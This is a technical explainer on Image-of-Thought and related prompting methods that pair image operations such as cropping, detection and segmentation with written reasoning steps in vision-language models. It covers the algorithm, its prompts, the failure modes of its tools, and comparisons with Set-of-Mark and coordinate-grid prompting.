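# Image-of-Thought and related prompting: pairing image operations with written reasoning steps in vision-language models

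## Background: how vision-language models read images, and what text-only reasoning leaves out

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts, scanned documents and screenshots. Image-of-Thought prompting is a technique for improving those answers. The model splits a question into smaller tasks, and software tools run an image operation, such as cropping, for each task. The model then answers with the resulting pictures, and a written step for each, in its input. *Image-of-Thought Prompting for Visual Reasoning Refinement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2024) introduced the technique, and several related methods also place pictures among the reasoning steps. These methods are motivated by how a VLM takes in an image and by what can go wrong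 when it reasons only in words.

### Visual question answering

Researchers mostly test these methods on visual question answering, in which a system answers an ordinary-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and published about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. To answer one of their examples, "How many slices of pizza are there?", a system has to find the pizza, tell the slices apart and count them. Other questions, such as whether a person in a photograph has 20/20 vision, also require some knowledge of the world.

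Because people word answers differently, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers per question. A system's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so an answer given by three or more people scores 1 and an answer given by one person scores 1/3. Their multiple-choice version took some of its wrong options from people who had answered without seeing the image, so that a plausible guess from the wording alone would often fail. On many later tests, accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right.

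### From pixels to tokens

Software often shrinks a large photograph before a VLM processes it. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, a photograph of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819 on its standard Claude models and to 2576 by 1449 on Claude 4.7 and later. Lettering 20 pixels tall in the original ends up about 8 pixels tall in the first case and 13 in the second. The guide warns that shrinking can make text hard to read.

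The limits vary a good deal between models. Zhou and colleagues tested Image-of-Thought on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that receives the same photograph at about 1365 by 768 pixels under OpenAI's published rules. GPT-6 Astra keeps it at full size by default, though a cheaper setting caps the image at 2,500 patches. Gemini 4 instead has a token budget per image, which Google's *Media resolution* page gives as about 1,120 by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240. Shrinking therefore handicaps the older experiments more than it would handicap tests on some models now on sale.

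The next step is to cut the image into small squares called patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, can classify images well when it processes them as a sequence of patches. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 of them. A visual encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the image.

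These vectors still have to fit into a language model, which represents each token of text (a word or piece of a word) as a vector too. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the open model LLaVA, describes a simple solution in which a trained matrix multiplies the encoder's output to produce vectors of the same length as those for text tokens. The language model receives these visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

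From there the model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the sequence. In a language model, this is p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all earlier tokens, in the notation of the VLM textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). In a VLM the probability also depends on the visual tokens. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token counts at each step, with weights that add up to one. The model's own sentences join the same sequence as the image, so any weight they receive leaves less for the image.

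### Chain of thought

Language models can do much better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few examples with step-by-step solutions, followed by a new problem. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only final answers, the model answered 27. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

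Wei and colleagues also tested where the benefit came from. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps when the model wrote a row of dots in their place, and when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The gain thus depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer, as one would expect if the model uses its earlier text as it continues.

The zero-shot form omits the worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then sent the question and reasoning back with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but did not improve consistently on the two commonsense tests.

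### What a written step leaves out

Reasoning only in words loses nothing when the problem is itself written in words, but it can lose detail when the problem includes an image. *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of several fruits. A VLM that reasons in text refers to fruit "at the top", which is too coarse to pick out both the orange and the banana. The phrase narrows the search but doesn't specify which pixels the model means, so a later step that relies on it is also vague.

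Later reasoning steps seem to rely more on the text already written than on the image. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention in eight VLMs as they wrote long answers. Attention to the visual tokens peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what drives an answer, so Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted every visual token partway through generation. This removed up to 59% of the prompt's tokens with a very small loss of accuracy.

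*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) and *Remember-R1* (2026) both call this decline "visual forgetting" and treat it as a defect. In the 2025 experiments, showing the image again at regular intervals immediately raised attention to it and improved the reasoning. The deletion test of Sammani and Deligiannis suggests a less alarming interpretation, that the models had usually written down what they needed early on. But it also implies that these models seldom corrected an answer by looking at the image again late in their reasoning, since deleting the image would otherwise have hurt their answers more. An early misreading then has a good chance of persisting to the final answer.

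Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much a false description of an image misleads a model. Before each of 4,973 questions about images, they inserted a conversation that described the image wrongly, while keeping the image itself in the input. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.24% of the questions correctly without the conversation and 14.96% with it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4V fell much less, from 60.49% to 52.00%, and the model sometimes corrected the description in its reply.

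The researchers had ChatGPT write the false descriptions, and a model's own errors might be subtler or easier to recover from. But in a smaller preliminary study that used the models' own errors, more than 59% of the answers still repeated the error, on questions the models had answered correctly in isolation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap between LLaVA and GPT-4V suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

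### Three methods that kept every step in text

The first attempts to apply chain of thought to images ran into this problem, and researchers dealt with it by improving the content of the text.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, trained models with under a billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Their first model received only text, and its accuracy fell from 81.63% to 69.32% when it wrote a rationale (a justification) before the answer. One question showed two magnets and asked whether they would attract or repel. The model, which could not see the picture, wrote that two south poles faced each other, reasoned correctly that like poles repel, and got the answer wrong. Invented details of this kind appeared in 56% of the 50 errors the researchers sampled.

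Multimodal-CoT works in two stages. One model receives the question, its context, the answer options and features from a visual encoder, and writes a rationale. A second model receives the same inputs plus the rationale, and writes the answer. Accuracy was 78.57% without any image, 79.37% with a caption of the image added, and 85.31% with the visual features. The caption helped little because a one-line description written without the question in mind leaves out most of what the question needs.

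DDCoT (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model that cannot take images to do the reasoning, and its basic version requires no training. The language model splits the question into sub-questions, answers those it can from general knowledge, and writes "Uncertain" for any that depend on the picture. A separate visual model looks at the image and answers those. The language model then receives all the answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes a rationale. The prompt for the final answer combines this rationale with the question and a caption of the image. The warning matters because ChatGPT tended to follow whatever rationale it received. In one example, it correctly said which nutrients the pictured foods provide when it had no rationale, but failed when given one that called oranges a good source of fats. Human raters scored the truthfulness of the rationales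 at 0.602 when the language model received a caption mixed in with the question, and at 0.855 with the full DDCoT procedure. In both cases, the language model receives the image only as text from another model.

*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that calls a single VLM twice. The VLM first receives the image and question and writes a scene graph, a structured list in JSON of the relevant objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It then receives the image, question and scene graph together and answers. The method helped most on tests of how objects relate. On Winoground, where a model has to match two images with two captions that use nearly the same words, GPT-4V's share of fully matched pairs rose from 33.5% to 43.3%. Its score on the general test MMBench rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%.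 A scene graph points to objects much more exactly than a phrase like "at the top", but the VLM writes it from its own reading of the image, so a misread object goes into the graph as a fact.

### Percentage points and relative gains

The papers in this field report improvements in two different units and often print a percent sign after both. A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. A relative gain divides that difference by the starting value:

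relative gain = (after − before) / before

| Result | Before | After | Difference in points | Relative change | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-3, ScienceQA questions with images | 67.43 | 69.96 | +2.53 | +3.8% | +2.53% |
| Gao and colleagues: Chameleon-7B, long-form answers | 22.1 | 25.2 | +3.1 | +14.0% | 14% |
| Mitra and colleagues: InstructBLIP, Winoground captions | 12.8 | 26.0 | +13.2 | +103% | +13.2 |
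| Zhong and colleagues: MiniGPT-4 after a false description | 37.12 | 5.75 | −31.37 | −84.5% | at least 31% |

The gains of Gao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues are close in points, although the printed figures make the first look more than five times as large. The 14% figure also comes from a test that scores how much a long answer overlaps with a reference text, not the share of questions answered correctly. The same gain in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is low, as the doubling for InstructBLIP shows, so a percentage means little without the two scores behind it.

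### A step made of a picture and a sentence

Multimodal-CoT, DDCoT and Compositional Chain-of-Thought differ in which model processes the image and when, but in all of them each reasoning step is text. A step can instead pair a visual rationale with a textual one. A visual rationale is an image, or part of one, that serves as an intermediate reasoning step, and a textual rationale is the written step that goes with it. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the textual rationale guides which visual information a tool extracts from the input image. Gao and colleagues use a small set of patches taken directly from the input image as the visual rationale. In the fruit example, a cut-out of the banana and a sentence about it would replace the phrase "at the top".

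Pairing image operations with written steps is meant to provide grounding, which means tying a statement to the part of the image that supports it. A cut-out identifies which pixels a step is about. It also adds new visual tokens late in the sequence, when attention to the original image has usually faded, and it gives a human reader something to check the sentence against. Including a picture in a step does not guarantee these benefits. A tool may cut out the wrong object, and a model that relies on its own earlier text may keep doing so even when the cut-out is correct.

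## How Image-of-Thought prompting works, step by step

Zhou and colleagues published the Image-of-Thought procedure both as pseudocode and as the prompts they used with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two differ slightly, and the prompts are the better guide to what the models did.

### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a question Q and an image I. It returns an answer A and a record of the steps behind it. With simplified function names, it runs as follows:

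```
SG_1, ..., SG_n = split_into_subgoals(Q)
for each sub-goal SG_i:
    Action_i = choose_action(SG_i)
    VR_i     = run(Action_i, I)
    TR_i     = write_reason(SG_i)
    MR_i     = <SG_i, VR_i, TR_i>
MRS = MR_1, MR_2, ..., MR_n
A   = refine_answer(Q, MRS)
return A, MRS
```

The model first splits the question into sub-goals (SG), such as "identify the buses in the image". For each sub-goal, it chooses an image operation, called an action, such as object detection. A tool runs the action on the image, and the resulting picture is the visual rationale (VR). The model also writes a textual rationale (TR) for each sub-goal.

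The code stores the three items as a triple, ⟨SG, VR, TR⟩, which Zhou and colleagues call a multimodal rationale (MR). After the last sub-goal, the code joins the triples in order into a multimodal rationale series (MRS). The model receives the series with the question and gives its answer. Zhou and colleagues call this last step "refining", although the model has not given an earlier answer to refine.

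### The two prompts

Two prompts carry out the whole procedure, one for planning and one for answering. The planning prompt contains the image, the question and, where the test supplies them, a hint and the answer options. It instructs the model to think step by step and to design a series of operations from a menu of five:

- zoom-in
- object detection
- segmentation, which separates an object from its background
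- colour-space conversion, in practice a switch to greyscale
- a spatial ruler, which draws lines that divide the picture into quadrants.

The model must write one numbered line per operation, in the form "action | object, reason |". The object is the thing in the picture that the operation applies to, and the reason is why the model chose that action. The prompt forbids any other output and tells the model not to answer the question directly. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the ban, but it keeps the reply regular enough for software to read and stops the model from committing to an answer before any tool has run.

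Software then extracts the target objects from the reply and calls the tools. The answering prompt contains the question and options again, a note that the original image comes first and the processed images follow in order, and the written reasons. As printed in the paper, it does not include a request to describe the images before answering.

Both prompts begin with the same instruction. It tells the model that it is an assistant helping people choose the right answer, that questions often come with insufficient information, and that its final answer must be one of the options. For GPT-4o, the researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model would pick the most probable token at each step, and capped output at 500 tokens.

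### An invented example

This illustrative example does not come from the paper. A photograph shows a kitchen shelf with a blue mug between two jars, each with a small label. The question is "What is written on the jar to the left of the blue mug?", and the options are flour, salt, sugar and rice. The correct answer is salt, and the jar on the right contains sugar.

In the planning call, the model receives the photograph, the question and the options, and might write:

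```
1. Object-Detection | blue mug, The question locates the jar by its position next to the mug. |
2. Spatial Ruler | whole image, Guide lines make it easier to tell left from right. |
3. Zoom-in | jar to the left of the blue mug, The label is too small to read at this size. |
```

The tools now produce three pictures: the photograph with a box around the mug, the photograph with guide lines across it, and an enlarged view of a jar. To make the enlargement, software passes the words "jar to the left of the blue mug" to a detector, gets back the coordinates of a box, and magnifies the area inside it.

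In the answering call, the model receives four images, starting with the original photograph, along with the question, the options and its own three reasons. If the detector found the correct jar, the enlarged label reads "SALT" and the question is easy to answer.

But a detector may respond mainly to the word "jar" and return the one on the right, and then the enlarged label reads "SUGAR". The reason attached to that picture, "The label is too small to read at this size", is true of both jars, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The model can catch it only by comparing the enlargement with the whole photograph and noticing that the jar is on the wrong side of the mug.

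### How the prompts differ from the pseudocode

With the published prompts, the model writes the entire plan in a single reply before any tool runs, although the loop in the pseudocode makes it look as if it works through the sub-goals one at a time.

| | Pseudocode | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Input for planning | Question only | Image, question, any hint and options |
| Choice of actions | One per pass through the loop | All in one reply |
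| Sub-goal | A separate item in the triple | No field of its own; action and object imply it |
| Input for the answer | Question and triples | Question, options, original image, processed images, reasons |
| Model calls for n sub-goals | 2n + 2, if each function is a call | 2 |

Two of these differences favour the prompts. A planner that has the image can avoid asking for objects that are clearly absent, and a model that receives the original image in the answering call can still use it when a tool fails. With three sub-goals, the prompts also need two model calls instead of eight.

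Even a literal implementation of the loop would not let the model react to what it finds. The functions that choose an action and write the reason each receive only the current sub-goal, and the model receives no images until the final line. The loop repeats the same procedure for each sub-goal independently.

The written reasons therefore differ from the steps of an ordinary chain of thought, such as the cafeteria problem of Wei and colleagues, where the second step used the result of the first. In Image-of-Thought, the model writes the reasons in one sequence, so the third can build on the wording of the first two. It can't build on what the first two pictures show. A reason such as "guide lines make it easier to tell left from right" explains the choice of a tool rather than recording an observation, and any interpretation of the pictures has to happen in the answering call.

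The operations are also independent of one another. Every tool runs on the original image I, so the zoom in the shelf example doesn't use the box the detector drew around the mug. Earlier plan-first systems allowed operations to use earlier results. In VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022, *Visual Programming*), the language model GPT-3 writes a short program without access to the image, and later lines can use the outputs of earlier ones. To decide whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the region to one side of them, and checks that region for a truck. A similar program would crop the area to the left of the mug before looking for a jar. In Image-of-Thought, the phrase given to the detector has to describe the whole spatial relation.

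### What a fixed plan rules out

Image-of-Thought is an example of open-loop prompting, in which the model plans all operations before seeing any results. *AdaPlanner* (2023), a paper on planning with language models, formalizes this as choosing the whole plan from a distribution ρ(· | g, o₁), where g is the goal and o₁ is the first observation. For Image-of-Thought, g is the question and o₁ is the original image. A closed-loop planner also conditions on what has happened since, so it can change later steps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction and classes HuggingGPT, which plans a full sequence of tasks from the user's request, as open-loop.

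The most direct drawback is that the model cannot correct a bad detection. If the enlargement shows the wrong jar, the model cannot crop the other one, because the answering call offers no tools. It also cannot zoom in again when an enlarged shop sign reveals a smaller line of text, unless it planned that step from the original image.

In *Reliable Thinking with Images*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that crop and zoom as they reason. On two tests with high-resolution images, they traced wrong answers both to picking a region that is irrelevant or too coarse and to reasoning badly about a good region. For instance, a model asked to find the nearest restaurant may crop one that is further away, and careful reasoning about that crop will not produce the right answer.

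Their remedy is to sample several complete attempts and discard the doubtful ones. The method scores a stage of an attempt by the entropy of its tokens, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It averages the k highest entropies in the stage and negates the result, so a higher score means a more reliable stage. It then removes low-scoring attempts and takes a weighted vote among the remaining answers. Zhou and colleagues ran Image-of-Thought with a single attempt at temperature 0, so there were no other attempts to compare.

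A fixed plan can also rest on a wrong assumption. The closest text-only relative of Image-of-Thought is ReWOO, in which a planner writes every step in one call, tools collect the evidence, and a final call produces the answer. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe a plan that looked up a person on Wikipedia and then extracted their age. The plan was sensible, but it failed when the retrieved text gave no age. In another example, a household simulation, the task is to put a vase in a safe, but the planner doesn't know which of about two dozen drawers, shelves and cabinets holds a vase. A plan fixed in advance would have to cover all of them.

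This problem affects Image-of-Thought less than those examples suggest, because the model sees the whole picture first. Zooming in on a photograph reveals nothing the camera did not capture, so it helps mainly when the model received a shrunken copy or overlooked something. But the plan is most likely to fail on the questions where zooming would help, since a model that has overlooked a small object will not plan an operation to find it.

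### What a fixed plan buys

Image-of-Thought prompting requires no training and no access to a model's internals, so a developer can use it with any VLM that accepts several images in one request. The image operations don't depend on each other, so the tools can all run at the same time.

Making only two calls also uses fewer tokens than a closed-loop method that resends all the images so far after each operation. Suppose a plan has n operations and every image uses the same number of tokens. Image-of-Thought sends one image in the planning call and n + 1 in the answering call, for a total of n + 2. The closed-loop method sends 1 + 2 + … + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. For three operations the totals are 5 and 10 images, and for six they are 8 and 28. Caching the repeated input would narrow the difference in cost.

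Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on text tasks. ReAct is a closed-loop method that cycles through a written thought, a tool call and the tool's output. Across six public tests with the same GPT-3.5 model, ReWOO on average used 64% fewer tokens and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, ReWOO scored 42.4% using about 2,000 tokens per question, while ReAct scored 40.8% using 9,800.

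Some of that advantage came from the 2023 model's limit of 4,096 tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Of 100 ReAct failures that the researchers examined, 18 hit that limit, while none of ReWOO's did. ReAct also had more reasoning failures, 76 compared with 51 for ReWOO. ReWOO did worse in two categories relevant to Image-of-Thought. Its tools failed to find the needed information in 29 cases, compared with 20 for ReAct, and its final call gave the wrong answer despite a sound plan and sound evidence in 11 cases, compared with 3 for ReAct.

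Xu and colleagues also made every tool return the message "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. An open-loop plan cannot get stuck retrying a broken tool, and the final call can still use the model's own knowledge. Image-of-Thought has a stronger fallback, since the answering call always includes the original image. But an enlargement of the wrong jar, unlike an empty reply, gives the model no sign that the tool failed.

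The wording of the final prompt can affect the results. Xu and colleagues found that telling the model to use the plans and evidence "with caution" improved results, and DDCoT warned its model that some of the answers might be wrong. Image-of-Thought's answering prompt has no such warning about its pictures, though one sentence would be enough to add it. The prompt introduces them as images with visual rationales already extracted, which if anything encourages the model to trust them.

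Zhou and colleagues ran the test with the largest images only on GPT-4o, because sending all the images back at once was difficult with Gemini. They also suspected that sending several images reduced the resolution of each, and that this lowered accuracy on some of the question types where the method did worse.

Adding more images can also make the reasoning that follows them worse. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) measured how well a model predicts each next token of a given chain of reasoning, with and without the intermediate images. A few images could help, but as the number grew, the model did as well or better without them. Background and other content unrelated to the current step made prediction worse, even when the useful part of the image stayed the same. This evidence is indirect, because the images in that experiment came between written steps, while Image-of-Thought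 puts them all before the answer. The planning prompt sets no limit on the number of operations, but the experiment suggests that a plan with six is not necessarily better than one with two.

### Do the picture and the text "naturally align"?

Zhou and colleagues argue that, because the visual rationales come from the textual ones, the two "naturally align". They present the method as a way to reduce hallucination, meaning plausible but unsupported statements, and to make a model's reasoning visible to people. Both benefits depend on each picture and its sentence being about the same thing.

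The pseudocode does not support the argument. It produces the picture from the action and the image, and the written reason from the sub-goal, so neither comes from the other. In the actual system, at most a short phrase connects a reason to its picture. For detection, segmentation and zooming, the tool receives a description of the target taken from the model's text, such as "jar to the left of the blue mug", and the result depends on how well a separate program handles that phrase. Greyscale conversion and the spatial ruler change the whole image, so they need no description.

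*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models request relevant image operations and whether the returned images correctly carry out those requests. It tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct on 1,200 problems that are hard to solve from a caption alone. The models could request highlights, drawn lines, crops and annotations, and a separate program carried out each request. GPT-5.4 then picked the most important visual step in each attempt and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1 on several criteria. The requests were nearly always relevant to the problem, with the four models averaging between 0.958 and 0.985. Scores for whether the returned image correctly carried out the request averaged only 0.594 to 0.630.

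The setting differs from Image-of-Thought because the models received each picture before requesting the next, and different tools edited the images. The grades are also somewhat noisy. Two people who checked a sample of 240 attempts judged 70.2% of the grades for carrying out the request to be fully reasonable, and 92.9% to be at least partly reasonable. But the difference between the two scores is far too large for this noise to explain. A VLM is good at choosing what to look for, but the picture it gets back often does not match its request.

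Mismatched pictures also did harm. Yan and colleagues compared attempts in which the models only planned their visual actions with attempts in which the program also carried them out. When the returned image did not follow the request at all, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on diagrams and other flat, structured problems and by 9.3 points on three-dimensional scenes, but rose by 2.2 points on real-world scenes. The case studies of Zhou and colleagues also include questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on its own but got wrong with Image-of-Thought. They attribute these errors to hallucinated visual or textual rationales.

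The mismatch also occurs without separate tools, in models trained to choose their own crops. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, examined two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. The crops were often irrelevant to the answer or did not contain enough to support it, even when the answer was correct. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Walk the Talk*, also describe a model giving a sensible reason for looking at an object and then cropping something else.

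The claim is true in a weak sense. A reason and a picture from the same plan line will usually concern the same sub-goal. But a reason written before the picture exists rarely makes any claim about the picture's content, so it rarely contradicts it. For example, "The label is too small to read" is consistent with any label. This also limits the method's value as an explanation. The series of triples shows what the model planned and what the tools returned, but not how the model used the pictures to reach its answer. Gupta and Kembhavi, who used the term "visual rationale" before Zhou and colleagues, meant an illustrated summary of each step in a VisProg program. That summary shows how the answer was produced, because the program's output is the answer. In Image-of-Thought, a new model call produces the answer and may or may not rely on the pictures.

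A separate check could help verify the alignment. Yang and colleagues have the model write a short label for what it expects each crop to contain. CLIP, a separate model, then scores how well the label matches the actual crop, and the score becomes part of the reward during training. A developer could run the same comparison between the two calls of Image-of-Thought, without any training, and drop or flag the pictures that score badly. In the shelf example, this would probably catch an enlargement of the mug. It would probably miss an enlargement of the wrong jar, because the right and wrong jars both have labels and neither crop shows whether the jar is to the left of the blue mug.

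## What each image operation contributes, and how it goes wrong

Image-of-Thought gives the model five image operations. Grounding DINO finds objects for detection and for zooming in. FastSAM segments the image. The Python Imaging Library, a general image-editing toolkit, converts the image to greyscale and draws the spatial ruler.

| Operation | Software | Input besides the image | Returned image |
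|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Grounding DINO | Description of the object | Whole image with a box around the object |
| Segmentation | FastSAM | Description of the object | Image with the object's outline picked out |
| Zoom-in | Grounding DINO, then a crop | Description of the object | Enlarged part of the image |
| Greyscale | Python Imaging Library | None | Whole image without colour |
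| Spatial ruler | Python Imaging Library | None | Whole image with a horizontal and a vertical line |

Zhou and colleagues counted how often the models chose each operation on more than four thousand MMBench questions. Object detection came first, followed by segmentation and zoom-in. The models seldom chose greyscale or the ruler, except on a few kinds of question, such as those about spatial relations or image quality. The counts record which operations the models requested, and these may not be the ones that helped.

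### Object detection and zoom-in

Grounding DINO takes an image and a piece of text, and returns boxes, each with the phrase it matches. Older detectors recognise only the categories in a fixed list, while this one accepts any wording. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, describe how it works. One network turns the image into more than 10,000 vectors, and another turns the text into fewer than 256. Layers of attention then mix information between the two sets. The detector scores each image vector xᵢ by its best match with any text vector tⱼ:

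score(i) = maxⱼ (xᵢ · tⱼ)

It keeps the 900 highest-scoring vectors and refines them into candidate boxes, each with its own final score.

A detector mistake does more damage in a zoom-in than in detection. If the detector picks the wrong jar, drawing a box around it leaves the right jar visible, but cropping to it removes the right jar from the image.

Mistakes are most likely when the phrase describes an object by its surroundings, as in "jar to the left of the blue mug." RefCOCO tests this skill by having the detector find the one object in a photograph that a phrase describes. The smaller version of Grounding DINO got 50.4% right with no training on such phrases, 74.0% once its training data included some, and 89.2% after further training on the task itself. Which of these versions a developer installs therefore matters a good deal.

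Unusual objects are also harder to detect. On LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand categories, the smaller version's average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and drawing accurate boxes) was 32.7 for the most frequent categories and 18.1 for rare ones. Liu and colleagues also report false positives, or boxes around things that don't match the text. In the RefCOCO test they took the highest-scoring box. Software that does this will return a box even if the object isn't in the photograph, which is a problem for a question such as "Is there a dog in the picture?"

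Detectors can also miss small objects. *Visual SKETCHPAD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 models a similar set of tools and, to address this problem, added one that runs the detector on 16 overlapping windows, each a third of the image's size, and returns those in which it finds the target. Two people judged 92.8% of GPT-4o's plans valid on a small sample of visual problems. Most of the errors came instead from tool failures, such as an undetected object, or from mistakes in answering simple questions about a picture.

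### Segmentation

FastSAM first outlines everything in the image without using the text. CLIP then compares the text with each outlined region, and FastSAM keeps the closest match. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Segment Anything*, designed it as a faster substitute for the Segment Anything Model (SAM). It takes 40 milliseconds per image, while the largest SAM takes about 2,100 milliseconds in its usual setting for outlining everything. Zhou and colleagues chose FastSAM for its speed.

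Because CLIP processes the regions one at a time, it can't take into account where a region lies relative to the others. In the shelf example, both jars would match "jar to the left of the blue mug" about equally well, and the mug might match best, since the phrase mentions it. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the text feature with sample pictures but don't measure its accuracy.

FastSAM's outlines are weaker on small objects. On LVIS, its average recall, roughly the share of objects it outlines acceptably, was 35.6% for small objects and 77.6% for large ones. Some tiny objects come out as near-squares. A poor outline of a small object can still have a high confidence score, because FastSAM takes that score from the box around the object, not from the outline.

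### Greyscale conversion and the spatial ruler

Greyscale conversion and the ruler have no target, so they can't pick the wrong object. Greyscale does throw information away. The standard conversion in the Python Imaging Library replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value:

L = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Converting an image to greyscale suits questions about brightness or noise, where colour is a distraction. It can also make a red jar and a green jar look identical, because a red of (200, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 102, 0) both become a grey of about 60. On MMBench's image-quality questions, the full method improved GPT-4o's performance and worsened Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

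The ruler's two lines make it easy to see whether something is in the left half of the picture, but most spatial questions are about two objects. If the blue mug is well to the right of the centre line, the jar on its left may also be in the right half. The lines also have no labels for the model to refer to in its text.

### Numbered marks

Set-of-Mark prompting gives every region of an image a label that the model can use in its text. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide the image into regions with segmentation software and print a number on each. A model can then write "the laptop is 9", and software can match the number to that region's exact outline.

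To place the numbers, the software sorts the regions from smallest to largest. For each region, it removes any part that a smaller region covers and prints the number at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If the number would hide almost the whole region, the software prints it slightly to one side.

Given 177 descriptions of objects in 100 photographs, GPT-4V correctly located 25.7% of the objects when it had to write the coordinates of a box, and 86.4% when it could pick a numbered region. Numbering the regions makes the task multiple-choice, which explains much of the gain. The quality of the regions also matters. In a related test that scores how well outlines overlap, replacing the software's regions with hand-drawn ones raised the score from 75.6 to 90.1.

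Numbered marks can also mislead the model. Asked which mark was the person in one photograph, GPT-4V gave the number of the backpack, which sat on the person's upper body. Numbers are poor marks for a page of arithmetic, as letters are for a scanned document. The open models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 could hardly use the marks.

Hu and colleagues measured how much the marks can hurt performance by testing two models with the original image, the marked image, and both together. V\*Bench consists of questions about small items in large photographs, and the spatial questions come from BLINK, a test of basic visual perception.

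| Test and model | Original only | Marked only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, GPT-4o | 66.0 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
| V\*Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5 | 42.0 | 51.3 |
| Spatial questions, GPT-4o | 72.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Spatial questions, GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5 | 78.3 | 79.7 |

Replacing the original image with a marked one lowered GPT-4o's score on V\*Bench by 17 points, and supplying both images raised it slightly above the score with the original alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the marks confuse the model. The recovery also fits a simpler explanation, that numbers and coloured masks cover small objects or change their apparent colour. On the spatial questions, where an object's position matters more than its fine detail, both models did better with the marked image than with the original.

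Marks don't always cause this harm. *STVG-R1* (2026) tested numbers drawn on video frames with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy at reading text in the frames barely changed, from 69.6% to 69.3%, and accuracy at locating text rose from 63.2% to 65.3%. How much a mark hides depends on its size relative to the object, so *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* (2025) shifts the label whenever the object's box covers fewer than 1,600 pixels (40 by 40). Image-of-Thought always includes the original image in the answering call, which was the safeguard that mattered most in Hu and colleagues' tests.

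### Coordinate grids

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduce SCAFFOLD in *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models*. The method prints a six-by-six grid of dots on a copy of the image, without segmenting it, and labels each dot with its row and column. Each dot is black or white, whichever stands out better against the background. For questions about a single image, the model also receives the original. The prompt instructs the model to write the nearest coordinates whenever it mentions a key object.

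GPT-4V was asked whether a bench was to the left of a potted plant. When told only to think step by step, it answered no. With the grid, it placed the bench between (3,2) and (6,4) and the plant between (3,6) and (6,6). The second number is the column, counted from the left, so comparing columns 2–4 with column 6 gave the correct answer, yes.

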